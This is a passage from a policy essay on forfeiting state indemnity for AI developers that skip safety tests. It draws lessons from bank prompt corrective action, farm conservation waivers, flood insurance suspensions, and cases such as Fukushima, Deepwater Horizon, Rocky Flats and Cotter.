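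None of this works well for a model whose weights the developer has published, since anyone can keep running a copy after the run-off ends. The state could refuse to cover such models. If it does cover them, it should charge a fee at release for the harm they may do in later years, because it will have little leverage afterward.

The same run-off should apply if a developer resigns from the scheme. Otherwise a company that could leave on 90 days' notice, as some banks can, might time its exit to avoid a condition that was about to become expensive to meet.

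### Making bank regulators act at a fixed point

A date for ending coverage is of little use if officials keep putting it off, as bank regulators did in the 1980s. In *Bank Supervision* (1991), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, sampled 72 cases of banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half of them, the regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. The regulators had many enforcement actions available but preferred to work informally with the banks.

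Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, now section 1831o of title 12, which ties regulators' duties to a bank's capital. The law sorts banks into five categories. An "undercapitalized" bank must stop paying dividends, limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. These restrictions take effect automatically. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent, it is "critically undercapitalized," and regulators have 90 days to put it under outside control. They can wait longer only if the bank's main regulator and the FDIC agree and document why. After 270 days, both must certify that the bank is viable.

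The 2008 financial crisis was the first serious test. The FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011) found that 117 banks became critically undercapitalized between January 2006 and March 2010. Regulators closed 105 of them within 90 days and the other 12 by day 129. Banks also had more capital left when regulators acted. One quarter before failure, the median bank had equity worth 1.76 percent of its assets, compared with minus 1.03 percent for banks that failed between 1980 and 1994. This is good evidence that a fixed deadline makes officials act sooner.

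But acting sooner did not reduce the losses. Bank failures from 2006 to 2010 cost the insurance fund about 25 percent of the banks' assets, up from about 21 percent in 1980–1994. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every failed bank that had gone through the process caused a loss, and that these losses were a similar share of assets to those from failed banks that had not. Neither comparison is an entirely fair test of the law, because the 2008 crisis was much more sudden than the slow decline of the 1980s, and FDIC officials warned that the loss figures were early estimates. Still, economists had expected losses to fall dramatically, and some had hoped they would disappear.

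The main weakness was the trigger, because a bank's capital falls only after its loans have gone bad and the bank has acknowledged it. In the inspectors general's sample of failed banks, examiners had rated the typical bank as troubled 275 days before it failed, but it became undercapitalized only 107 days before. The inspectors general also found that, of 108 failed banks that had gone through the process, 20 dropped straight from an acceptable category to the critical one, so the milder restrictions never had time to work.

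Congress had foreseen some of this, and the 1991 law also told regulators to set numerical standards for loan quality and earnings and to take formal action against banks that missed them. After complaints about the burden on banks, Congress removed that requirement in 1994. Regulators then wrote broad guidelines and seldom used them. The FDIC began action under these standards only twice between 2006 and 2010. GAO reports that more than 80 percent of the banks that failed had been on a regulatory watch list, for over a year on average. It also found that in many cases regulators took no enforcement action until a bank's final days, or took none at all.

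A missed safety test should be a better trigger than bank capital because it comes before the harm and is simpler to verify. Banks report their own capital, and about half of the worst-rated banks that the FDIC supervised had to make material corrections to their reports between 2008 and late 2010. A developer's own estimate of how dangerous its model is would be at least as unreliable. Automatic consequences should therefore depend on facts an inspector can check, such as whether a listed test took place or an audit report arrived on time.

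### Farmers who judge their neighbors

US farm policy gives officials much more freedom to excuse a breach. Under a 1985 law, farmers can lose federal payments if they grow crops on easily eroded land without protecting the soil, or if they drain wetlands to plant crops. Within the Agriculture Department, the Natural Resources Conservation Service inspects farms and the Farm Service Agency withholds the money. But a farmer can appeal to a county committee, which can grant a waiver if it decides the farmer acted in good faith. Most of the committee's members are farmers elected by other farmers in the county.

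GAO's *Agricultural Conservation* (2003) reports that between 1993 and 2001 the Farm Service Agency waived the penalty in 4,948 of 8,118 cases, or 61 percent. Farmers stood to lose $59.6 million, and the agency gave back $40.4 million. Other officials, appeal bodies and courts returned another $6.5 million, so farmers lost only about a fifth of the original amount.

Many committees gave no clear reason for their decisions. GAO examined the records of 48 waivers and could not find a clear basis for 34. One Nebraska committee excused eight violations by a single farmer in 2001, although the Conservation Service had already excused 16 of his violations over three years.

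The totals are stronger evidence than the 48 waivers because they come from the agency's national database. GAO read the waiver records at local offices in five states, which it had chosen partly because their figures looked odd, so the waivers there may have been unusually poor. GAO also surveyed the official responsible for inspections in each of the roughly 2,500 local offices, and 2,015 of them (79 percent) replied. About a third thought that the Farm Service Agency did not adequately justify its waivers. These officials were not neutral, because they had seen committees excuse violations they had reported, but the written records mostly support them.

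Waivers also discouraged inspectors from looking for violations. Some told GAO that they had less reason to report a farmer if a committee would excuse him anyway. Others disliked punishing people they lived among and advised for most of the year. An AI agency could have the same problem if its staff depend on developers for early access to models and hope to work for one of them later.

Committees became more lenient after Congress made the penalty harsher. Until 1996, they could reduce a farmer's payments in proportion to the violation. A law that year removed this option for most violations, leaving committees to take away all of a farmer's benefits or none. According to the yearly figures in GAO's report, farmers lost about 27 percent of the money at stake in 1993–1996 but only 11 percent in 1997–2001. The department also cut the number of inspections and gave conservation rules less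 priority in those years, so the new law may not explain the whole drop. Still, Farm Service Agency officials complained to GAO about the all-or-nothing choice. An AI statute that offered only full forfeiture or a waiver would probably produce many waivers too.

The conditions may have worked to some extent anyway. Erosion on the land they covered fell by 35 percent between 1982 and 1997. Farmers converted about 235,000 acres of wetland a year before the law and 27,000 a year in 1992–1997. Better machinery and other conservation programs contributed, and GAO could not separate their effects from those of the threat. A farmer who received a good-faith waiver also had to correct the problem within 12 months, and many farmers could not be sure of getting a waiver. In one set of GAO survey results, seven of 17 local officials said their county committee excused all or almost all violations on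 easily eroded land, and nine said it excused none or almost none. The sample is small, but a farmer who didn't know how his committee would rule had some reason to protect his soil.

A later audit, GAO's *Farm Programs*, found that the Farm Service Agency granted 243 of 301 requests (81 percent) for good-faith waivers over wetland violations between 2010 and 2018. The earlier 61 percent was a share of all violations, not of requests, so the higher figure does not show that committees became more lenient. Inspectors also found very few violations. In North and South Dakota, which have the most wetland acres, they identified fewer than five violators a year from 2014 to 2018 on about 417,000 tracts of land.

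In 2021 the Farm Service Agency told its offices to document their reasons better. But the Conservation Service resisted GAO's recommendation that its staff consistently report violations they happened to notice. It replied in 2024 that it might lack the authority and that reporting would damage its relationships with farmers.

### Suspending a town from flood insurance

The National Flood Insurance Program has stricter deadlines. It offers federal flood insurance only in communities that adopt and enforce rules about building in flood-prone areas. After the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which runs the program, issues a new flood map, it suspends any community that fails to adopt the required rules by a date published in advance. If a community has adequate rules but doesn't enforce them, the agency first puts it on probation and adds a surcharge to its residents' policies.

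After a suspension, residents can't buy or renew federal policies, but existing policies last until they expire, up to a year later. Homeowners notice the suspension quickly, because lenders generally require flood insurance for mortgages in the riskiest areas. Homeowners can then press the town council to adopt the rules before there is a flood.

If a flood comes before the council adopts the missing rules, residents suffer for its failure. Homeowners whose policies have expired have no federal insurance for the damage. Even if the president declares a disaster, the law restricts federal aid for rebuilding in the mapped flood zones. But a community can remove that restriction by rejoining the program within six months of the declaration, so the council can still adopt the rules after the flood.

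That leniency makes sense for a town, since the people who need the aid did not write its building rules. It would be a serious mistake for an AI developer, because a company that could restore its indemnity by running a skipped test after a disaster would have little reason to run it before. An AI statute should give the developer time to correct a breach, but only until harm begins.

### Who should decide

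Automatic consequences are most useful at the start, when they can be small. The following timetable would suit a developer that has missed a listed safeguard but hasn't caused any harm.

1. On the day an inspector confirms the breach, the state stops covering the developer's new models until the developer has corrected it.
2. After 30 days, the developer pays a monthly surcharge on the affected model.
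3. After 90 days, the developer's coverage ends and the run-off begins.
4. The deadline can move once, by up to 90 days, if two separate bodies agree in writing before it passes.

Under this timetable, coverage ends if nobody makes a decision. Discretionary enforcement instead keeps the developer covered until an official is willing to act, and officials who fear the consequences can wait.

The surcharge can be large enough to matter without ruining the developer. In the invented case, skipping the test raises the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 2 percent to 5 percent, which adds $5.7 billion to the state's expected bill. Spread over a year, that is about $475 million a month. In just over two months, the developer would have paid more in surcharges than the $1 billion cost of the test. Nobody can measure real AI risks this precisely, but even a surcharge a quarter of that size would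 be hard to ignore. It also gives officials an option between destroying the company and forgiving it, which the farm committees lacked after 1996.

The usual objection to automatic rules is that they punish trivial breaches. Bank regulators raised a similar objection in 1991, when GAO proposed automatic triggers for unsafe practices as well as for low capital. They doubted that anyone could quantify every part of a bank's operations, especially the quality of its management, and they wanted room to consider the facts of each case. GAO replied that its triggers would reduce their discretion without eliminating it, which seems right for AI too. The automatic steps should apply only to a short list of important safeguards, while a minor breach such as a late form should lead to a fine. A developer that corrects an honest mistake within 30 days would lose very little.

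An independent board should make the decisions that still require judgment, such as whether a substitute test was good enough. It should not include anyone from the agency that approved the developer's framework. The farm committees are a strong argument against letting developers choose the members. Long fixed terms and a budget that doesn't depend on the government in power would help the board make unpopular decisions.

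The board would be difficult to staff because most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, hold shares in one or might want a job at one. I would give the votes to people like retired judges and accident investigators, and have technical experts testify before them. This board would be slower and would sometimes misunderstand the evidence, but it would have less reason to be lenient with developers.

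A board could also be too strict. If the country really did depend on a single developer, a board that considered only the breach might do more damage by ending coverage than a waiver would. The statute can let the board decide whether there was a breach and let a named minister excuse it for a stated national reason. Federal contracting has a similar exception. GAO explains that an agency can't normally award a contract to a company that the government has barred, unless the agency's head finds a "compelling reason." An AI statute should define its exception more narrowly, because almost any large developer could claim there is a compelling reason to excuse it.

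Courts are more independent than any board, but they are slow and act only if somebody sues. The insurer of the vessel Monarch waited two and a half years for a ruling. A developer that loses its indemnity will sue, but after a waiver nobody may have the right to sue. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should generally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. An AI statute would have to explicitly allow lawsuits challenging waivers. Rival developers would be the natural plaintiffs if they have to share the cost of a disaster through a levy. In the invented case, a waiver would cost them up to $40 billion.

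The easiest check on waivers is to make the agency publish, for each one, which safeguard the developer missed, why the agency excused the breach, what the developer must do next and how many earlier waivers the developer has received. A count of earlier waivers would have made the Nebraska farmer's record hard to defend. The agency can withhold details that would help an attacker.

Someone also has to check those reasons after a disaster. When a bank failure causes a large enough loss to the insurance fund, the law requires the relevant inspector general to review how regulators supervised the bank. The Offices of Inspector General used 120 of these reviews in their 2011 evaluation, which is why so much is known about when examiners first saw trouble. A similar review after every large AI payout would cover every waiver the developer received. An official who expected such a review might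 think longer before signing a waiver.

A legislature can still repeal any of these rules. Congress dropped the numerical standards for banks three years after it asked for them, before a crisis had tested them. It removed proportionate penalties for farmers eleven years after it created the program. A legislature could rescue one developer within days of a disaster.

Repeal is nevertheless harder than a waiver. It needs a majority, it happens in public, and opponents can use the vote at the next election. The statute can make repeal harder still by giving others a financial interest in enforcement. If the money recovered from a developer went directly to the rivals that had paid the levy, a legislature that forgave the debt would be taking $40 billion from companies well equipped to sue.

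## Checking the threat against what governments did after past disasters

Most of the evidence so far about how governments behave after a catastrophe comes from economic models, small oil spills and a bank with many competitors. Four harder cases are the Fukushima nuclear accident, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, contamination around the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado, and the US government's dispute with the mining company Cotter over radioactive waste.

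Four famous cases are more useful for finding out what stopped a government from withdrawing protection than for estimating how often governments enforce. They can't show how often because they are known for their huge sums or odd outcomes, and two of them arose under the same American nuclear law. Sometimes the government had no legal power to withdraw protection, and sometimes it had the power but preferred not to use it. A legislature can fix a lack of power by writing a better statute, but better wording does much less to make an unwilling government act.

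| Case | What protection did the company have? | What breach did anyone establish? | What did the state take away? | Who paid the victims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | State indemnity of ¥120 billion and a possible exemption for exceptional natural disasters | None, because liability did not depend on fault | It refused the exemption and later took control of the company | The company, with state money that it and others must repay |
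| Deepwater Horizon | A $75 million cap on damages | Crimes (2012) and gross negligence (2014) | New federal contracts, for 15 months; BP gave up the cap itself | BP |
| Rocky Flats | Federal indemnity | Environmental crimes (1992) | None of the indemnity | The contractors, whom the Treasury repaid |
| Cotter | A disputed claim to another company's indemnity | None, because Cotter settled | The government refused to pay, and the case continues | Cotter, for its share |

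### Fukushima: refusing the exemption and rescuing the company

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Japanese law made the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), liable for the damage without a cap and regardless of fault. TEPCO could avoid liability only if the tsunami counted as "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character."

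Within two weeks of the magnitude 9 earthquake, the government's chief spokesman said the exemption was out of the question, even though an earthquake that large might seem to qualify. A TEPCO shareholder sued the state over its position, and the Tokyo District Court rejected the claim in 2012.

The government did refuse protection after a catastrophe, but this refusal was easy to make. If the exemption had applied, nobody would have owed the victims compensation, and the law would only have required the government to take "necessary measures" to help them. Refusing the exemption gave victims a claim against a large company, as removing a liability cap does, and kept the compensation off the government's books for a while.

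TEPCO couldn't pay on its own. Its net assets before the accident were about ¥2.5 trillion, and by early 2024 it had paid out roughly ¥11 trillion in compensation. The state's indemnity for earthquakes and tsunamis covered only the first ¥120 billion for the plant. Beyond that amount, the law let the government decide whether it needed to help.

After the Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan's government chose to keep TEPCO in business. In August 2011 parliament created a public body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation. The government gives the corporation bonds, which it converts into cash for TEPCO to pay victims. The ceiling on these bonds began at a few trillion yen and reached ¥15.4 trillion after a government decision in December 2023. By then the official estimate of the accident's total cost was ¥23.4 trillion, including ¥8 trillion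 for dismantling the reactors, which TEPCO has to fund separately.

TEPCO pays no interest on the money. The state plans to recover it in several ways:

- For compensation, all of Japan's nuclear operators pay a yearly contribution. TEPCO pays an extra one, which the corporation sets according to what TEPCO can afford.
- For decontamination, estimated at ¥4 trillion, the corporation hopes to sell its TEPCO shares at a profit. By a common estimate the price would have to reach about ¥1,500, which it had not done by the end of 2024.
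- For storing contaminated soil, estimated at ¥2.2 trillion, the money comes from the state's energy budget.

Since 2020 Japan has also been collecting ¥2.4 trillion from electricity customers, including those of companies that never owned a reactor, through grid charges spread over 40 years. Japan's Board of Audit estimated in 2018 that recovering the money could take until the early 2050s and cost the state up to about ¥218 billion in interest.

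Such generous terms can undo much of a forfeiture. In the invented case used in earlier sections, losing the indemnity costs the developer $40 billion. If the state let it repay that sum in equal installments over 30 years without interest, the debt would be worth only about $20.5 billion today at a discount rate of 5 percent. A minister could truthfully announce that the company would repay every dollar, even though it would keep almost half the benefit of its indemnity. The developer would then run the safety test only if it thought the government was at least 68 percent likely to enforce, up from 35 percent.

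TEPCO's owners did suffer. The share price fell by more than 90 percent, the company stopped paying dividends, and its top managers left. In 2012 the state-backed corporation bought ¥1 trillion of new shares and took just over half the voting rights. But existing shareholders kept their diluted stakes, and banks and bondholders got their money back. That was partly because TEPCO had about ¥5 trillion of bonds that ranked ahead of victims' claims, so a bankruptcy would have paid bondholders before victims. An AI statute should put victims, and the state's claim for what it has paid them, ahead of the developer's lenders, or a government will face the same problem.

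The government also needed somebody to run greater Tokyo's power supply and manage three wrecked reactors, and no competitor was ready to do either. A leading AI developer would be easier to replace than TEPCO, although after some kinds of accident the developer's own engineers might be the only people who understood what the model was doing.

Taking control of TEPCO gave the state a new conflict of interest, since it now loses money when it punishes the company. Japan's nuclear regulator still barred TEPCO from running its largest remaining plant from April 2021 to December 2023 because of security failures, which kept the company from earning the profits it needed for repayment. The regulator was a separate body created after the accident, so the ban is decent evidence that regulatory independence helps.

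TEPCO didn't break any condition that could have made it lose an indemnity, so Fukushima can't show whether Japan would have enforced such a condition. A parliamentary commission called the accident man-made, but liability was no-fault, so the finding didn't change who owed the money. The case does show how a rich country treated a company it could legally have left to fail. Japan paid the victims, punished the owners somewhat, and spread the rest of the bill over decades.

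### Deepwater Horizon: a company that could pay

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The Oil Pollution Act capped BP's liability for damages at $75 million, not counting the cleanup. BP soon said it would pay legitimate claims above the cap. In June, after a meeting at the White House, it agreed to set up a $20 billion compensation fund, and in October it waived the cap in court while denying gross negligence.

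So the government never had to remove BP's liability cap. BP probably expected to lose it anyway, since a safety violation that caused the spill would have been enough to void it. Public anger was intense and BP wanted to keep drilling in the Gulf, so insisting on a cap worth less than half a percent of the fund would have been a bad bargain.

BP's waiver also spared victims a long wait. Judge Carl Barbier found BP grossly negligent on September 4, 2014, more than four years after the explosion. If the fishermen and hotel owners had needed that ruling before they could collect more than $75 million from BP, many would have gone out of business first. The federal oil spill fund could have helped, but only up to $1 billion per incident.

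The ruling raised the maximum civil penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel, or about $13.7 billion in total. But in the settlement that a court approved in 2016, BP's civil penalty was $5.5 billion, about 40 percent of the maximum, as part of a $20.8 billion package spread over many years. The government accepted this even though it had won the argument about gross negligence. Settling may have been sensible, since an appeal could have delayed restoration of the coast, but a developer's lawyers would expect a similar discount after an AI disaster.

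The US government instead took away BP's eligibility for new federal contracts. On November 15, 2012, BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal charges, including manslaughter and obstructing Congress, and to pay $4 billion. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended the company on November 28, citing a "lack of business integrity." BP's conviction under the Clean Water Act later triggered an automatic disqualification.

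BP kept its Gulf oil leases and its existing contracts, including those to supply fuel to the US military, so the government did not cut off anything it was using at the time. BP sued in August 2013, and the British government filed a brief supporting it. On March 13, 2014, the agency lifted the ban in exchange for five years of ethics and safety commitments, which an independent auditor would check. Within a week BP was bidding for new leases.

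This looks much like ending coverage for a developer's next model while keeping its current ones covered. The government did impose the penalty and used it to get changes inside the company, but the penalty came two and a half years after the explosion, lasted less than 16 months, and ended before the court had ruled on gross negligence.

Deepwater Horizon is weaker evidence about what a government would do if it had to choose between ruining a company and leaving people unpaid. BP's bill eventually passed $65 billion, and it paid by selling assets and cutting its dividend. Making BP pay both punished it and helped the victims. In an AI disaster large enough to need the backstop, the developer would already have run out of money.

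### Rocky Flats: an indemnity that survived a guilty plea

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. Dow Chemical ran it for the government until 1975, and Rockwell International ran it until 1989, when the FBI raided the site and production stopped. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid a fine of $18.5 million.

Neighbors had sued both companies in 1990, saying that plutonium had contaminated their land. Claims Journal's *Former Rocky Flats Contractors Ordered to Pay $925 Million* (2008) reports that a jury found for the landowners in 2006 after a four-month trial, and that two years later the judge ordered the companies to pay up to $725 million in compensation plus $200 million in exemplary damages, which are meant to punish. An appeals court threw out that judgment in 2010. After another appeal revived the case, the parties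 settled in May 2016 for $375 million.

Neither Rockwell nor Dow expected to bear the cost of the Rocky Flats settlement. *Rocky Flats Case Settled* (2016), a press release from Rockwell Automation, one of Rockwell's successors, announced the settlement and the expected indemnity in the same paragraph. The Associated Press (2016) reported that Rockwell's share was $244 million and Dow's was $131 million, and that both wanted full repayment. The Energy Department said only that it was liable for some of the claims.

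The government paid all of them. The Washington Examiner's *Obama Administration Paid $375M Settlement to Dow, Boeing in Its Final Week* reports that the Treasury made the payments in January 2017 without announcing them. Boeing had bought parts of Rockwell. The article's source is an Energy Department official who declined to be named, but the account is consistent with the department's 2023 report to Congress, which lists the case among its indemnity claims and says that federal payments have run to several hundred million dollars.

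The official cited the Price-Anderson Act, which obliged the government to indemnify these contractors. That indemnity applies even after willful misconduct, so Rockwell's guilty plea gave the department no obvious grounds to refuse it.

A government determined not to pay might also have argued that the indemnity didn't cover the landowners' claims. The Act indemnifies liability from a "nuclear incident," and after their first defeat on appeal the landowners had accepted that they couldn't prove one. They won the second appeal because the court allowed ordinary nuisance claims for what it called lesser nuclear occurrences. The government might have lost this argument, because its contracts with the two companies may have contained other promises, and later courts have treated the appeal ruling as an outlier. Still, nothing in the public accounts shows that the department tried hard to avoid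 paying.

Besides the fine, Rockwell owed about $4.2 million for false claims it had made to the government about its environmental performance. The two amounts together came to roughly 9 percent of what the Treasury later repaid for Rockwell's share of the settlement.

Congress had made the important decision about Rocky Flats long before 2017, so the case does not show a failure of nerve that year. Brown (2021) recounts in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* that Congress considered excluding gross negligence, willful misconduct and bad faith from the indemnity in 1957, and again before it renewed the law in 1988, but declined both times. In 1988 it also rejected a proposal for subrogation, a form of victim-protecting forfeiture that would have let the government pay the victims and then recover the money from the contractor at fault.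 The House tried to add a similar accountability rule during the next renewal, but the final 2005 law left it out.

Brown wrote the history for a group of these contractors, so it presents the results as wise policy. It also openly reports that, before both renewals, the contractors told Congress they would decline to work for the department without this kind of protection. They said the alternatives were federal employees or less competent companies with nothing to lose.

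The department therefore lacked power in 2017 partly because it had depended on contractors in 1988. A legislature drafting the conditions of an AI indemnity could face the same pressure, years before any disaster, from companies whose models it already uses. The best time to insist on forfeiture is before developers rely on the indemnity and before the government relies on developers who refuse to work without it, a period that may be short for military and intelligence work.

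### Cotter: what happens when the government refuses

In the Cotter dispute, the government did try to avoid paying. Mallinckrodt Chemical Works began processing uranium in St. Louis for American atomic weapons in 1942. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Energy Department, promised to indemnify Mallinckrodt "and other persons indemnified" against nuclear claims connected with the contract. In 1966 the commission sold leftover radioactive material to a private company, which soon failed. The company's lender took the material and sold some of it in 1967 to Cotter, which wanted to extract the valuable metals.

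More than 500 people sued Cotter, Mallinckrodt and others in 2012, alleging that radioactive waste had caused illness and deaths in the St. Louis area. Cotter settled and then asked the government for about $15 million to cover the settlement and its legal costs.

The government had resisted from the start. When a judge ordered the Energy Department to send someone to settlement talks in 2018, the department declined in a letter dated the day before the meeting. It later argued that Cotter had never been its contractor and had bought the material for its own profit. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) adds that the first private buyer had taken the material "as is," and that the government had licensed Cotter to handle it but had not chosen to offer indemnity.

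The Court of Federal Claims agreed and dismissed the case in 2023. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such claims, reversed that decision in February 2025. Judge Taranto (2025), in *Cotter Corp., N.S.L. v. United States*, reasoned in three steps:

1. The Act defines a "person indemnified" as the contractor and "any other person who may be liable," so Cotter did not need a contract with the government.
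2. Making the material was one cause of the harm, even if Cotter's handling of it was another.
3. The chain of sales from the government to Cotter was short, and it was plausible that officials could have foreseen the public's exposure.

The ruling lets Cotter's claim go forward but awards no money. The court had to assume that Cotter's factual allegations were true, and the company still has to prove them. The government asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, warning that it exposed taxpayers to as much as $16.6 billion per incident. Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Passes on US Challenge to Nuclear Indemnification Ruling* (2026) reported in May that the Court had declined.

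The argument in Cotter was about who was covered, so nobody had to decide whether the company broke a safety rule. That makes the case weak evidence about forfeiture for a breach. But it does show the risk of loose wording, because a broad definition meant to help victims may now protect a company that allegedly mishandled the waste for its own benefit.

An AI statute could easily repeat this. Suppose a covered developer sells a copy of its model to another company, which strips out the safeguards and causes a disaster. If the statute indemnifies "any other person who may be liable," the second company could claim an indemnity whose conditions it never accepted. The statute should define victims broadly and indemnified companies narrowly. In 1962, Congress limited the indemnity for nuclear incidents abroad to the contractor and people working under a government contract or project, but, as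 Taranto pointed out, it kept the broad definition for incidents at home.

Two other provisions of the 1962 agreement hurt the government. The first provided that the government's obligations would survive the end of the contract, and the second that they would not be affected if the contractor failed to meet its own. The court cited the second provision when it rejected the argument that Cotter had failed to give proper notice of the lawsuit. It added that a formal demand for payment would have been futile, partly because the department's letter had already made its position clear. An agency that announces a refusal early may therefore lose its procedural defenses.

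The Supreme Court declined the case 14 years after the residents sued. The residents didn't have to wait that long, because Cotter had already settled with them and was arguing about reimbursement. Cotter could afford to settle because the bill was small. If a developer owed $200 billion and had $50 billion in assets, its victims would have to wait for the outcome of the government's lawsuit, unless the statute made the state pay them first.

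*Expanded Interpretation of Price-Anderson Act Is Another Positive Sign*, a law firm's article in the National Law Review, welcomes the ruling and expects it to encourage nuclear projects, because companies can now rely on a broad promise. That is a fair point against refusing indemnity aggressively. If the government disputes an indemnity whenever it can, the promise is worth less to careful companies as well as careless ones, and a developer that doubts it has less reason to accept conditions in exchange.

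### Could not withdraw, or would not

Rocky Flats and Cotter are mainly evidence about the law. In Rocky Flats, the indemnity had no exception for misconduct, so Rockwell's crimes gave the department no grounds to refuse it. In Cotter, officials were willing to refuse indemnity, but the courts stopped them. Neither case suggests that an agency with a clear power to withdraw indemnity would be too timid to use it.

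Fukushima is the better evidence of whether a government is willing to carry out the threat, and it is less encouraging. Japan's government could have refused to finance TEPCO but chose not to. It did refuse the exemption and took most of the company away from its shareholders. It seems to have financed TEPCO mainly to keep the company operating and able to pay victims. This fits the prediction that under victim-protecting forfeiture, a government would back down mainly because of the firm's value.

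The US government also refused to cover manufacturers' losses over the herbicide Agent Orange, and the refusal held. Hercules, a chemical company, made Agent Orange for the US military during the Vietnam War. Veterans who said it had made them ill sued the manufacturers, which settled in 1984 for $180 million. Hercules and another manufacturer asked the government to reimburse their shares. Their argument was sympathetic, because the government had specified the product and compelled them to supply it. The government still refused, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled in its favor by six votes to two.

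The companies lost because nobody had expressly promised to indemnify them, and the Court would not infer such an open-ended promise from their contracts. The chemical company DuPont did have an express indemnity in its contract for a Second World War munitions plant, and when it sought cleanup costs, the Federal Circuit enforced the indemnity against the government in 2004. American courts appear to enforce the promise as written. If Congress leaves a condition out of the indemnity, the government is unlikely to be able to rely on that condition later, however badly the company behaved.

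Hercules shows that the government will refuse to reimburse a company with a good moral claim, at least when the veterans have their settlement and the company's survival isn't at stake. But the government was refusing to make a new promise, which is easier than withdrawing an existing one from a company it still needs.

None of these cases involved a state withdrawing an expressly promised indemnity after a catastrophe because the company had broken a safety condition. If a clear example exists, it is not well known. But governments have seldom had the chance to do this. The main US nuclear indemnities are not forfeited when a company breaks a safety condition. The space launch law excludes willful misconduct, but no American launch accident has yet produced claims large enough for the government to pay anything. Officials have so rarely had the legal power, the proof and a disaster all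 at once that an AI developer could not safely assume either that they would enforce the condition or that they would back down.

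## Penalizing a developer the government depends on

The Energy Department had no power to make Rockwell repay its indemnity after Rocky Flats, because Congress had refused to grant that power. Between 1985 and 1988, members of both chambers tried to make nuclear contractors pay for accidents they caused through gross negligence or willful misconduct. The contractors, who ran the government's bomb factories and weapons laboratories, threatened to leave.

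### The fight over nuclear contractors

In June 1985, Keiki Kehoe told a House committee on behalf of several environmental groups that the department should compensate the public in full for an accident and then sue any contractor whose negligence had caused it. This was victim-protecting forfeiture with a very low threshold, since ordinary negligence would have been enough. Later versions were narrower. Brown, who wrote his history for the contractors, quotes a draft memorandum in which Morris Udall, the chairman of the House Interior Committee, opposed making the government bear the whole cost of "an accident that is the fault of a reckless contractor." By October, Udall's draft bill covered only willful or wanton conduct by a contractor's directors and executives.

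The department would have been the agency recovering money from contractors, but it soon became a leading opponent of the idea. In October 1985, its acting assistant secretary for nuclear energy said it "would not object" to recovering money after gross negligence or willful misconduct. Contractors began lobbying hard against this the same month. By February 1986, the department was advising Congress to avoid those terms because they were imprecise and might drive contractors away. In May 1987, Energy Secretary John Herrington said he would recommend a veto if the bill created these problems or imposed "severe" civil penalties.

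The contractors had a reasonable case. Nuclear insurers told the Senate in April 1987 that a market for covering only gross negligence or willful misconduct was "very remote indeed." A contractor working for a modest fee would have risked the whole company on whether a court later judged a mistake negligent or grossly negligent. In *Price-Anderson Act Nuclear Accident Liability Protection*, Fultz (1987) told a House subcommittee on behalf of the GAO that critics also expected companies to leave the program, prices to rise, and litigation to delay payments to victims. The last objection fails if the government pays victims first, as Kehoe had proposed.

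Supporters replied that financial liability would give contractors a reason to run their plants safely. In *Nuclear Liability II* (1987), the League of Conservation Voters backed the House amendment and complained that the existing law exempted contractors from all accident liability. In its *1987 Scorecard Vote* (1987) entry on commercial reactors, the League argued that a protected industry has no incentive to take safety measures. That is too strong, since an accident can also destroy a plant or end a manager's career. But the League was right about the exemption. A contractor would pay none of the compensation, however reckless it had been. Five members of the House Energy Committee wrote in the committee's 1987 report that this was bad policy.

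The GAO took no position because it had not studied the question. Neither side seems to have had good data on whether indemnity made contractors careless. The FBI raided Rocky Flats less than ten months after President Reagan signed the new law. The raid is consistent with the supporters' argument, but one badly run plant is not enough evidence to settle the question.

| Date | Who voted | Proposal | Result |
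|---|---|---|---|
| March 1986 | Senate Energy Committee | Recover payments after gross negligence or willful misconduct | Rejected, 3–12 |
| July 8, 1987 | House Energy Committee | Civil penalties and recovery | Failed, 21–21 |
| July 29, 1987 | Full House | Civil penalties and recovery | Rejected, 193–226 |
| March 16, 1988 | Full Senate | Civil and criminal penalties for breaking safety rules | Adopted, 94–0 |
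| March 16, 1988 | Full Senate | Recovery, limited to the contractor's award fee | Set aside, 53–41 |

Brown's floor-vote figures match those in the roll-call database Voteview. According to Voteview (1987), the House amendment would have let the attorney general sue a contractor that caused a nuclear accident through gross negligence or willful misconduct. It would have passed if 17 members had switched sides. Voteview records the Senate's near-unanimous vote in *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 474* (1988) and the vote to set recovery aside in *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 475* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Higher Liability for Nuclear Plants Voted* described the second proposal as aimed at nuclear power plants, but both Voteview and Brown say it concerned contractors. The newspaper also reported that the Senate voted 47 to 43 against an independent board to review safety at the aging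 weapons plants.

The last row of the table gives the most reason to doubt that a milder penalty would win more support, because the size of the penalty cannot have been the only objection. Senator Dale Bumpers had amended the proposal so that a grossly negligent contractor could lose no more than its award fee, but the Senate still set it aside. In 2001 the House passed an even milder rule, which covered only intentional misconduct by senior staff and limited recovery to the profit on the contract. Congress dropped that rule too before the final 2005 law.

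### Would the contractors really have left?

The threat was briefly tested when the department's authority to indemnify new contracts expired in August 1987 and Congress did not renew it for a year. Probe International's *Act limiting nuclear liability heads for home strait* (1988), a reposted news item from *Nature*, reports that the University of California nevertheless agreed to keep running the laboratories at Livermore, Los Alamos and Berkeley under what the item calls the War Powers Act. This was presumably Public Law 85-804, which grew out of a wartime statute and also allows indemnity.

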